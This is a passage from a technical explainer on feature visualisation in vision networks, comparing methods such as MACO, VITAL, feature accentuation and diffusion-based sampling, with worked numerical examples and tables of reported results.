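Here m is the average opacity of the image. A fully opaque image scores zero, however strongly it activates the unit. Suppose a neuron detects a dog's ear, and keeping only the ear opaque, at 20% of the image, gives an activation of 9. The new objective is 9 × 0.8 = 7.2. Making another 30% of the image opaque to show the rest of the head might raise the activation to 10, but the objective would fall to 10 × 0.5 = 5. The rest of the head becomes transparent because it adds too little to the activation.

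Transparent does not mean background, however. For the gravel unit, the gravel should stay opaque, and a lizard should become transparent.

The opaque area is also a poor measure of how much of the image a unit responds to. Suppose a channel detects a texture, and its total activation is proportional to m, the opaque share of the image. The new objective is then proportional to m(1 − m), which is largest when m is one half, so half the image would become transparent even though the texture activates the channel equally well everywhere. The article presents transparency mainly as an aid to interpreting neuron objectives, because the whole image matters for a channel objective.

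*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) describes a transparency map that requires almost no extra computation. The program stores and averages the gradients it already calculates at every step. Areas with large average gradients stay visible, and the rest fade out. Fel and colleagues argue that this helps prevent confirmation bias, because people may otherwise read meaning into unimportant parts of the image.

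A gradient map shows where small changes would have affected the activation during optimisation, but not what happens when part of the image is missing. The opacity method tests this at every step by replacing the transparent parts with random content. One could check a gradient map in the same way afterwards, by filling the faded areas with noise and measuring the activation again.

### Backgrounds that accompany a feature

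Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue in *VITAL* that activation maximisation does not discourage irrelevant content, such as backgrounds that often appear alongside a feature, so this content can appear in a visualisation. For example, a unit that detects part of an animal's face may be active in many photographs containing grass, because animals often stand on grass.

This is only part of the explanation. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation should separate causes from correlations, so grass in a visualisation must either raise the activation or come from another source, such as the regulariser or the starting image. If it raises the activation, the unit uses grass to some extent, at least in the synthesised image.

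The risk is greater for methods that imitate photographs, including VITAL itself. VITAL changes the image until its activations in selected layers have a similar distribution to those for a set of reference photographs, rather than maximising the unit's activation. If the reference photographs contain grass, matching their activations can reproduce the grass even when the unit doesn't respond to it.

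Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they calculate with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through the network and estimates how much each earlier activation contributed. In their example, a unit in ResNet-50 detects ears. One channel in an earlier block was active on the ears and another on the background, but only the activation on the ears was relevant to the unit. The weighting removed irrelevant content that otherwise appeared in VITAL's visualisations.

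The weighting removes a background only if its estimated relevance is low. For the gravel unit, a correct estimate should keep the gravel and remove the lizard, but an incorrect one could remove what the unit detects. Measuring the unit's response to the gravel and the lizard separately would check the estimate independently.

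## Which remedies remove the artefacts, and what does each one add?

*Feature Visualization* ranks the remedies by how strongly they restrict the image. With no restriction, optimisation produces adversarial patterns. At the other extreme, researchers search a dataset for photographs instead of synthesising images, which brings back the problem of working out which part of a photograph the unit responds to. In between, stronger restrictions usually give more realistic images, but they also make it more likely that something in the image comes from the restriction rather than the unit. Adversarial training falls outside this scale because it changes the network instead of the image.

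### Penalties on fine detail

The total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Take three rows of six pixels:

- A single edge (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) has a total of 1.
- Faint noise (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1) has a total of 0.5.
- Full-contrast stripes (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) have a total of 5.

The program removes the noise if the penalty for it is larger than what the noise adds to the activation. But the penalty for the stripes is ten times as large, so the program may also remove or widen stripes that the unit uses on photographs, such as a zebra's. Some versions of the penalty square the differences. The penalty for the edge is still 1, but for a gradual rise from 0 to 1 in five equal steps it is only 0.2, so the program tends to soften edges.

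Blurring the image after every step also limits fine detail more than broad shapes. Suppose each step adds an amount g to the strength of a wave in the image, and the blur then multiplies that strength by k. The strength levels off at kg/(1 − k). A broad wave that keeps 99% of its strength at each blur can grow to 99g, while a fine wave that keeps 50% stops at g. Olah and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a penalty that depends on frequency. Blurring limits the fine detail in real edges and fur as much as it limits noise.

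A bilateral filter does less damage because it averages only neighbouring pixels with similar values, which preserves strong edges. It still removes faint texture, so the visualisation of a unit that detects soft fur could lose the fur and keep the outline around it. The unit would then look more like a shape detector.

### Random shifts, scaling and rotation

The program can shift the image slightly before every step instead of penalising a pattern. For example, a shift of one pixel turns the 2, 1, 2, 1 grid left by strided convolutions into 1, 2, 1, 2. If both positions are equally common, the average is 1.5 at every pixel and the grid disappears.

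Scaling and rotation work against patterns that need an exact size or angle. *Feature Visualization* reports that even slight transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a method that reduces high frequencies.

Some units, however, need a pattern in an exact place, such as the shape detectors that Cadena and colleagues found in VGG-19. With a neuron objective, a large shift moves the pattern away from that place, so the program may smear the pattern or draw several copies to cover the possible shifts. Rotations of a few degrees are probably less harmful, since the oriented units that Mohan and colleagues tested typically kept at least half their response after larger rotations.

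### Changing the route with Fourier preconditioning

Preconditioning rescales the directions in which the optimiser moves. Here the optimiser works in the decorrelated Fourier coordinates described earlier, where each step changes broad waves far more than fine ones.

Let z be the list of rescaled wave strengths and S the fixed calculation that turns them into pixels, so that x = Sz. Every image x corresponds to exactly one z, so optimising z instead of x doesn't change which image has the highest activation a(x). The local peaks are also the same, because the gradient with respect to z is Sᵀ∇a(x), where Sᵀ is the transpose of S, and it is zero exactly when ∇a(x) is zero.

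A small example shows how the route changes. Suppose an image contains one broad wave of strength u and one fine wave of strength v, and the activation is

a = −(u − 1)² − (v − 1)²

The peak is at u = 1 and v = 1. The program starts from zero with a step size of 0.05.

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ascent, 20 steps | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Fine wave scaled to one tenth, 20 steps | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Fine wave scaled to one tenth, 2,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.86 |

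After 20 steps, the preconditioned image contains almost no fine detail, but after many more it approaches the same peak. Subtracting a penalty of v² from the activation instead moves the peak to v = 0.5, and more steps will not restore the detail this removes.

Real activations have many peaks, so a different route can also lead to a different peak. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. With preconditioning, the images looked much better and developed faster, but the researchers warn that the methods are hard to compare fairly because each needs its own settings.

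The benefit of the Fourier representation comes from rescaling its coefficients. Without rescaling, the transform only rotates the coordinates, and ordinary gradient ascent takes the same steps as it would in pixels. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* credits the frequency representation with suppressing noise, but its algorithm has no rescaling step. If the program follows that algorithm exactly, the random transformations must be suppressing the noise.

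Colours need separate treatment because red, green and blue values in photographs usually rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and used a Cholesky decomposition to find uncorrelated colour coordinates. For two colour channels with equal variance, a correlation of 0.9 and equal gradients, a step in the new coordinates changes shared brightness 19 times as much as the difference between the channels. This slows the growth of rainbow-coloured noise, but also of real red-green contrasts.

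### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* combined preconditioning with random transformations for most of its images. The program ran for 2,560 steps in the decorrelated coordinates, using the optimiser Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step it transformed the image in this order:

1. Add 16 pixels of padding on each side, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
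3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Adam divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of that coordinate's gradient. When the coordinates are pixels, the steps are nearly equal in size, much like the L-infinity direction that increases high frequencies. In the rescaled wave coordinates, equal steps still change broad waves more than fine ones, though by a smaller factor than ordinary gradient ascent would. If broad waves are typically ten times as strong as fine ones, they change about ten times as much with Adam, compared with a hundred times as much with ordinary gradient ascent.

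The recipe of Fourier coordinates and random transformations does not remove repetition, because the channel objective still rewards copies of the same feature. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* used both for 1,000 steps and still found clusters of ladybirds and butterflies in MobileNet's class images. Visualisations of MobileNet's middle layers showed honeycombs, grids and other tilings.

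Fine detail can also return in newer networks. Fel and colleagues used the recipe's method to make ten images for every ImageNet class in a vision transformer, then averaged their frequency content. The images had much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs, unlike images from older networks such as VGG. This fits the small example above, where preconditioning slows the growth of fine waves but doesn't stop it if the gradient keeps reinforcing them.

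### MACO fixes the strength of every frequency

Fel and colleagues developed magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO) to prevent this growth altogether. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes and changes only the phases:

φ* = argmax a(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))

Here F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, r lists the average magnitudes in a set of photographs such as ImageNet, φ lists the phases, and i is the square root of −1. The program starts with random phases. At each step it builds the image, takes random crops that cover about 25% of it on average, adds uniform noise and updates the phases by following the gradient. The published experiments used 256 steps. No penalty weight needs tuning, and the program adjusts half as many numbers as the 2017 method.

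The choice was motivated by experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The program can therefore draw almost anything with natural magnitudes, including unnatural arrangements. For example, the four-pixel rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) both contain waves whose magnitudes are all 1. They differ only in the phase of one wave, but the first is a single dot and the second fills the row. Likewise, an image with the frequency content of an average photograph can contain eyes scattered across a field of fur.

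Fixed magnitudes can also remove or add content. A photograph of a picket fence has unusually strong waves at the spacing of the fence, and MACO cannot reproduce that peak. For a unit that detects plain blue sky, MACO has to add detail that the unit may not respond to, because the image must contain as much fine detail as an average photograph. The transparency map can fade some of this detail out.

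Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 Fourier method and with optimisation directly in pixels. Both alternatives used the same ten transformations. Each method produced 500 class images for a vision transformer (ViT), a transformer that accepts several patch sizes (FlexiViT) and a CNN (ResNetV2). The comparison used three measures:

- Plausibility distance measures how far an image is from the nearest photograph of its class, using the network's intermediate activations.
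- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the whole set of synthesised images with a set of photographs, using features from another network, Inception v3.
- Transferability is the percentage of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class. The table gives the lowest and highest results among six classifiers.

| Network | Method | Plausibility distance (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Transferability |
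|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1473 | 230.68 | 64–96% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1815 | 250.25 | 25–61% |
| FlexiViT | Pixels | 1866 | 247.12 | – |
| ViT | MACO | 1097 | 241.68 | 48–84% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1817 | 257.81 | 25–62% |
| ViT | Pixels | 1920 | 268.59 | – |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1248 | 312.66 | 82–97% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1837 | 318.15 | 20–64% |
| ResNetV2 | Pixels | 1933 | 346.41 | – |

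MACO did best throughout, although its FID advantage on ResNetV2 was small. Transferability is the most informative measure because a pattern that exploits one network's peculiarities should not work on six others. But a feature that only one network has learned would not transfer either, even if the image showed it correctly.

In a further test on FlexiViT, the components that together made MACO's images more natural also made them activate the target unit less. With all its components, MACO reached an average class score of 5.12 and an FID of 211.0. Without the transparency map, the crops and the noise, the class score rose to 11.7 and the FID worsened to 324.5. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative visualisation may sometimes need to depart from natural frequencies, for instance to reveal a spurious feature, and would then score worse on their measures.

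### VITAL matches the features of photographs

VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, addresses repetition more directly. It matches activations to those of its reference photographs by sort-matching, a technique from style transfer.

Suppose a channel has activations of 4, 1 and 3 at three positions in the synthesised image, and 0, 5 and 2 in a photograph. The program pairs them by rank, the largest with the largest and so on. The targets for the three positions are therefore 5, 0 and 2. The loss is the mean squared difference, which is 1 here, and the program changes the image to reduce it.

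Sort-matching penalises unnatural repetition. In the earlier example, a channel objective scored a repeated pattern (49 positions at a strength of 3) higher than an object (12 positions at 5). If the photographs have the same activations as the object, the sort-matching loss is 0 for the object and about 7.8 for the pattern.

However, ranking discards position, so moving the 12 active positions elsewhere in the channel leaves the loss at 0. Matching deeper layers restricts the arrangement somewhat, because each activation there depends on a larger region of the image. Even so, Görgün and colleagues report that all the methods they tested, including VITAL, have difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

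To visualise a class, VITAL uses random photographs of that class as references. For a hidden unit, it uses the patches that activate the unit most, taken from different photographs. It also applies small penalties on total variation and overall magnitude. Generating a class image takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and generating an image for a hidden unit takes two to three minutes.

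The table shows how often the visualised network assigned images to their intended class, and how often CLIP did so when choosing from text descriptions. CLIP was not used to make the images. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics.

| Network | Method | Visualised network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% |
| ResNet-50 | MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% |
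| ResNet-50 | DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% |
| ResNet-50 | VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | – | 69.11% |
| ViT-L/16 | Fourier | 25.30% | 1.67% |
| ViT-L/16 | MACO | 44.33% | 3.93% |
| ViT-L/16 | VITAL | 99.80% | 68.17% |
| ViT-L/16 | Photographs | – | 64.78% |

VITAL's images for ViT-L/16 scored higher with CLIP than photographs that the transformer had classified correctly. This shows that the images are typical of their classes, but it doesn't establish which features the transformer uses. VITAL matches its images' activations to those of labelled photographs, so we would expect the class to be recognisable even if the network relied on an odd detail to identify it.

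The MACO figures are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In the experiments by Fel and colleagues, six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images for ResNetV2. Here, ResNet-50 recognised only 29% of the images made for itself. The networks and image sizes differ, and MACO may be sensitive to such settings. Since the developers of each method ran the comparison in which it scored best, an independent test that tuned every method equally carefully would be more convincing.

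### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph and exaggerates whatever activates the unit. The objective is

a(τ(x)) − λ‖f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))‖

where x₀ is the photograph, τ is a random transformation such as a crop with added noise, and f gives the activations of a chosen layer. The last term keeps the new image close to the photograph as the network represents it. The program applies the same transformation to both images and averages the objective over 16 transformations at every step. It stores the image in Fourier coordinates.

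The result depends on λ and on the layer where distance is measured. With λ at zero, new content appears across the whole photograph, and with a very large λ almost nothing changes. Measuring distance in pixels gives faint patterns all over the image, much like those in an adversarial example. An early layer works best because changes then concentrate on details that already activate the unit. A late layer permits visible distortions that barely change the activations at that layer.

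This method can insert an object that was never there. When the program increased the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, parts of the iguana began to look like a school bus, although the original photograph suppressed that score more than almost any other. The size of the change is therefore not evidence of whether the photograph contained the feature. A photograph that already shows the feature perfectly will change little, because there is nothing left to exaggerate.

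*Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends a mask that shows the changes only where the original photograph contributed to the activation. Researchers usually scale such masks separately for each image, so even a tiny contribution can look important. The paper instead scales them across a large set of photographs, so the mask can hide the whole image if nothing in it activates the unit. The mask is only as reliable as the method that estimates each region's contribution.

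### Generators and the problem of credit

A learned prior gives the most photorealistic images. One common kind is a generator, a network trained on photographs to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The program adjusts the code instead of the pixels, so the result is always an image that the generator can produce. Other methods use a model that estimates how probable an image is, and increase that probability together with the activation. A simpler version penalises patches that differ from the nearest patches in a database of training photographs.

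Learned priors suppress noise and keep objects whole, but they can add whatever usually accompanies a feature. If a unit responds only to fur and the generator has learned to draw dogs, the result may be a complete dog with eyes and a nose. A unit that detects dogs could produce the same image. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the prior's contribution from the unit's, so they designed MACO without a learned prior.

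That is true of a single image, but further measurements can help. Painting out the eyes and measuring the unit's activation again would show whether they affect it. One could also repeat the visualisation with a generator trained on different photographs. Content that appears with only one generator probably comes from that generator, though content that appears with both could still come from a bias they share, such as placing the subject in the centre.

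### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the prior explicit. They ask how a unit's activation should change the probability of each natural image, instead of looking for a single best image.

Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) the unit's activation. The aim is a new distribution, q, whose average activation is at least some chosen level and which otherwise stays as close as possible to p. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q(x)·log(q(x)/p(x)) over all images. Minimising it with the average activation held at the chosen level gives log(q(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) + a constant, or

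q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x))

The strength β depends on the chosen activation level. At β = 0, q is the same as p, and a larger β gives more weight to images that activate the unit.

Suppose the only two images are a photograph of gravel, with probability 0.999 and activation 2, and a noisy adversarial pattern, with probability 0.001 and activation 5. Activation maximisation always selects the pattern. With the new formula, the result depends on β.

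| β | Probability of the gravel | Probability of the pattern | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 2.06 |
| 2 | 71.2% | 28.8% | 2.86 |
| 3 | 11.0% | 89.0% | 4.67 |

The two become equally likely at a β of about 2.3. If the pattern had a probability of one in a billion, that β would be about 6.9. A better model of natural images therefore raises the β at which adversarial patterns return, but a large enough β still brings them back.

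In the same framework, an ordinary regulariser R(x) acts as a hidden prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)). This is because the image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The total variation prior gives a blank image the highest probability, so it describes photographs poorly.

Even with a perfect prior, maximising probability can produce an image unlike the typical ones that sampling gives. If every pixel value varied independently around grey with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable image would be plain grey. But a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so a typical sample would lie about 388 units from grey, and sampling would almost never produce an image close to plain grey.

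Zhou and colleagues also criticise collections of top dataset examples because they use a hard cut-off. Many of the chosen images therefore lie just above the cut-off, and a small change in it can replace them. In a two-dimensional test where both methods had an average activation of 7, the hard cut-off moved the distribution further from the original than the new formula did (0.62 against 0.51, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap).

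### How a diffusion model draws the samples

Nobody can write down p for photographs, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Their method, EnergyDPS, starts from pure noise and repeats four steps:

1. Use the diffusion model to predict the clean image hidden in the current noisy one.
2. Combine the prediction with the current image and some fresh noise, to get a slightly less noisy image.
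3. Measure the unit's activation on the predicted clean image, and compute its gradient with respect to the current noisy image.
4. Add this gradient, multiplied by β and a step size, to the less noisy image.

These samples only approximate q. Exact sampling would require the ratio between q and p at every noise level. This ratio is unknown, so EnergyDPS substitutes the activation on the predicted image. The advantage is that the method works for any unit without further training.

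The program departs from the formula in two further ways. It switches the guidance off at any step where the activation exceeds a preset limit, and it defines s as 0.3 times a channel's maximum activation plus 0.7 times its average positive activation. Zhou and colleagues report that this mixture helps suppress repetitive texture. In the invented example with 49 positions, however, the object scores 2.36 and the repeated pattern 3, so the mixture reduces the reward for copies without removing it. The maximum would need a weight of at least 0.47 for the object to score higher. Any remaining protection against repetition has to come from the diffusion model.

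### Results on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional version of DINOv3. They visualised features from a transcoder, a close relative of a sparse autoencoder, and adjusted each method to reach about the same activation as the top four ImageNet photographs. DiffExplainer, one of the methods they compared, steers an image generator through its text prompt. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic ratings of image quality, where higher is better. The table covers 100 randomly chosen features. The last row comes from a separate test with the diffusion model trained only on photographs of faces.

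| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.4228 | 4.4869 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.3259 | 6.7460 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.5791 | 6.7821 |
| EnergyDPS, faces only | – | 0.4790 | 6.7421 |

EnergyDPS had the highest ratings, though its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM was negligible. It also led in a lower and a higher layer, but in the higher one its QualiCLIP rating was almost the same as MACO's (0.4283 against 0.4274). Raters in a small blinded study also found its images the clearest. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

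The comparison with MACO may not have tested the method by Fel and colleagues, which changes only phases. Zhou and colleagues expand the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describe a program that changes pixels directly for 1,000 steps.

The image-quality ratings are weak evidence of whether the prior has distorted a feature. A model trained only on faces is a poor prior for features that detect candles or tennis courts, yet its images still scored higher than MACO's on both measures. Zhou and colleagues say that readers should interpret the images relative to the chosen prior.

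Another experiment used a second form of guidance to pull the samples towards a particular reference image. The samples came to resemble the reference, while the feature's activation stayed about the same. Very different images can therefore activate a feature about equally, and the additional guidance determines which of them appears.

The activation level also affects the interpretation. For one feature, weakly activating samples showed green surfaces and the lines of a court, while strongly activating ones showed a tennis ball. An image at maximum activation would have shown only the ball. But stronger guidance moves the samples away from the diffusion model's usual output. For another feature, a measure of this distance rose from 29.7 at an average activation of 6.17 to 64.66 at an average of 16.17. The distance between two unguided sets was 0.32. Images of one feature should differ from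 images in general, so some increase is inevitable, and the figures do not show how much of the change is unnatural.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues had already raised this objection to methods that force explanations to look natural.

### The methods compared

| Method | Constraint | Artefact reduced | Bias introduced |
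|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation penalty | Small differences between neighbouring pixels | Speckle and fine noise | Soft edges; missing stripes and fur |
| Blurring at each step | A limit on each wave, lowest for fine ones | High-frequency noise | Loss of real edges and texture |
| Random shifts, scaling and rotation | High activation after small movements | Gradient grids and position-dependent noise | Smeared or repeated content for units that need an exact position |
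| Fourier preconditioning with colour decorrelation | None on the final image; slower growth of fine waves and colour contrasts | High-frequency and coloured noise | Broad shapes and muted colours if the program stops early |
| MACO | Average natural magnitude for every frequency | Excess high-frequency energy | Unneeded detail; weakened regular patterns |
| VITAL | Activations distributed as in reference photographs | Repetition and unnatural colours | Content copied from the references |
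| Feature accentuation | Closeness to one photograph in a chosen layer | Changes unrelated to the photograph | The photograph's content; inserted objects |
| Generator prior | Only images the generator can draw | Noise and fragmented objects | Familiar objects and settings from the generator's training |
| Energy-guided diffusion | Closeness to a diffusion model's images at a given average activation | Noise and unrepresentative extremes | The diffusion model's habits; hidden unnatural evidence |

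## Does the network process these images as it processes photographs?

A high activation shows that an image drives a unit, but not how. Most units take input from many earlier units, and different combinations of these can produce the same activation.

In an invented example, a "dog" output is a weighted sum of the activations of three earlier units. One unit detects ears and another detects fur, each with a weight of 1. The third has a weight of 2 and detects a fine grid that hardly ever occurs in photographs. A photograph of a dog might activate the ear unit at 3 and the fur unit at 2, for an output of 5. An optimised image could activate only the grid unit, at 6, for an output of 12. This image correctly shows that the grid raises the "dog" output, but the grid plays no part in the network's response to the photograph.

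### How far the activations exceed those of photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) compared synthetic images with photographs for 45 channels of GoogLeNet. The synthetic images were made with the 2017 method, and the photographs were among those in ImageNet's validation set that activated each channel most. The synthetic images almost always produced activations about ten times as large as the photographs did.

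Repetition probably explains part of this gap, because the comparison used each channel's average over all positions. In the earlier example with 49 positions, if every position responded as strongly as those covering the object, the mean would rise about fourfold, although the strongest response would not change.

The researchers also tried stopping the optimisation when the activation matched that of the photographs. The resulting images looked no more natural. They had much less colour contrast than ordinary visualisations and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Matching the activation is therefore not enough to make a synthetic image comparable to a photograph.

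As a stricter test, Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, compare each synthetic image with whichever of about 1.4 million ImageNet photographs produced the highest activation. They use an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients to search the codes of an image generator. For one class output in a close variant of AlexNet, the synthetic image reached an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best photograph.

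Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units in each of four layers in seven networks and found superstimuli for the vast majority. Gradient noise cannot explain these results, since their program never computed a gradient. Some of the images also exaggerated relevant content. For example, the image for a "loudspeaker" output had features that resembled loudspeakers, although it did not show a realistic one.

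### A superstimulus for a model of the face area

The face-area image from *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (May 2026) shows how much such a comparison depends on its details. TRIBE v2 takes the activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, as input and predicts the brain activity a scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the cortex. The researchers optimised a greyscale image to raise the average prediction over the 104 points of the fusiform face area while lowering the average over the rest of the cortex.

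| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise (average of five) | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The response to the optimised image is about four times the response to the photograph when both are measured from the average response. When they are measured from the response to noise, the values are 0.359 and 0.100, and the factor falls to 3.6.

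The researchers ran the optimisation from five starting points and reported the highest result, but they used a single photograph and did not search for the one that produces the strongest response in the model. The best photograph from a large collection, as in Xiao and Kreiman's comparison, might produce a response closer to that of the optimised image. TRIBE v2 also learned from video, whereas every image here was a still picture repeated for 64 frames. Above all, these are model predictions, so they do not show that a person's face area would respond four times as strongly.

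All five greyscale images contained facial features, so this superstimulus is not arbitrary. But when the researchers allowed colour, the optimiser added high-frequency texture and a pink and teal tint over the face. The predicted response hardly changed, at 0.343. The researchers think the added texture was adversarial and contributed to this response. If so, two images can have almost the same activation even if one relies more on the face and the other partly on adversarial texture. The image with the clearest face also did not have the highest activation.

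### Comparing activations layer by layer

Researchers can check whether a network processes an image in the usual way by looking at the layers between the input and the unit being visualised. Geirhos and colleagues proposed such a check in *Don't trust your eyes* and applied it to the class outputs of GoogLeNet, because it is known what these units should respond to. The "cat" output, for example, should respond to cats. Photographs of the same class should activate somewhat similar units in the intermediate layers, and a good visualisation of that class should activate similar units too.

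The check has five steps:

1. Choose ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten visualisations of each class output with the method from *Feature Visualization*.
2. Run the visualisations and ImageNet's validation photographs through the network, leaving out photographs that it classifies wrongly.
3. Take two images at a time and calculate how similar their activations are in each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers.
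4. Average the results for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a visualisation of the same class.
5. Rescale the averages so that same-class photographs score 1 and different-class photographs score 0.

Spearman's rank correlation measures similarity by ranking all the activations in a layer for each image and calculating how well the two rankings agree. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and opposite rankings give −1. The activation gap does not lower the score by itself, because an image that activated everything in a layer ten times as strongly as a photograph would still have a correlation of 1 with it.

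If s is the average for same-class photographs, d the average for different-class photographs and v the average for visualisations, the rescaled score is

(v − d) / (s − d)

For example, if s is 0.40, d is 0.30 and v is 0.31, the score is 0.1. A score near zero means that a cat visualisation is about as similar to a cat photograph as an aeroplane photograph is, so the visualisation and the cat photograph may still have something in common. The researchers left out a few layers in which s and d differed by less than 0.01, because the score means little there.

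The visualisations scored close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and higher in the last third, so the activations become more alike only late in the network. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, which use the sizes of the activations instead of their ranks, gave the same overall pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues also considered whether the visualisations scored badly simply because they are unlike the training data. They recalculated s and d with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and from NINCO, which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The researchers concluded that either unfamiliarity does not explain the bad scores, or visualisations are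 far more unfamiliar than the NINCO photographs.

This control is weaker than it may seem because it compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas the original check compares a synthetic image with a photograph. A closer equivalent would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats, or with cut-out cats on a plain background.

### What the late agreement means

Some agreement in the last layers follows from the objective. The "cat" output depends directly on the layers just before it, so an image that raises the output must activate at least some of the features in those layers that count towards "cat". As Geirhos and colleagues point out, similar activations in a late layer do not show that earlier layers processed the images in the same way.

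The agreement does not appear in every experiment either. Görgün and colleagues took a network's activations for five dog breeds from the layer just before the class scores and reduced them to points on a two-dimensional map. The photographs formed five clusters, one for each breed. Visualisations made with the 2017 Fourier method gathered at a single point, away from all the photographs.

Such maps distort distances, so the gap on the map does not reliably measure the difference. The visualisations may also have been poor examples of the method. In the same study, networks often failed to assign such images to the intended class, and there is little reason to expect a misclassified image to resemble that class in the last layers.

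The DeepInversion images on the map also fell in the correct clusters, although people could hardly recognise a dog in them. An image can therefore match photographs in a network's late layers and still give people little insight into what the network recognises.

Methods that keep images near the natural distribution do better on the layer-by-layer check. *Feature Accentuation* repeated the check with Pearson correlation, and conventional visualisations again scored low. Images that started from a photograph scored higher. With a moderate penalty for departing from the photograph, they were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. When the penalty was very strong, the score stayed very high in early layers but fell in later ones.

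A high score means less for such images, because the method itself keeps their activations close to those of a photograph. Such a score does not show that the unit normally uses the content the program added.

### Could the visualisation isolate a single cause?

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a visualisation and a photograph may differ in low-level features, but they expect both to produce similar activations in layers that respond to object parts and complex concepts.

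One possible reply is that optimisation separates causes from correlations, as *Feature Visualization* argues. Photographs of dogs share grass, blurred backgrounds and a subject near the centre, as well as ears and fur. An image of ears alone would lack most of these, so it would resemble the photographs less than they resemble each other, but it could still correctly show that ears activate the output.

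An invented layer with six units shows how low the score could fall:

| What the earlier unit detects | Photograph of a dog | Image of ears only |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 6 | 9 |
| Fur | 5 | 0.1 |
| Noses | 4 | 0.3 |
| Grass | 3 | 0.2 |
| Sky | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wheels | 1 | 0.4 |

The ear unit is the most active in both columns, yet Spearman's correlation is −0.03. Spearman's correlation gives equal importance to the order of the other five units, which is mostly noise in the second column. Pearson's correlation is 0.63 because it takes the sizes of the activations into account. But Geirhos and colleagues found the same pattern with Pearson's correlation, so this weakness of rankings cannot be the whole explanation.

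Layout is another possible cause of low scores. The check compares activations position by position, so an ear in the top left corner does not match an ear in the centre, and the scattered pieces in many class visualisations would score poorly. Early layers record position in fine detail, while GoogLeNet averages over all positions shortly before the class scores. Some of the rise in the last third may therefore come from the loss of layout. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much.

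These objections easily explain why a visualisation scores below 1, but not why it scores as low as an unrelated photograph, near 0, which is harder to explain. An image of ears should have an advantage over a photograph of an aeroplane, which contains no ears. The aeroplane photograph does share general properties with the dog photographs, such as smooth areas and natural colours, which could cancel this advantage. But the two effects would have to roughly balance through two thirds of the network, which would be a coincidence.

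The low scores are therefore good evidence that these visualisations differ from photographs in more than their background. They are weaker evidence for Geirhos and colleagues' broad conclusion, because the check covered only class outputs, in one network, for ten classes and one visualisation method. A unit in an early or middle layer has fewer layers before it in which the processing of visualisations and photographs could diverge, so its visualisation might score differently.

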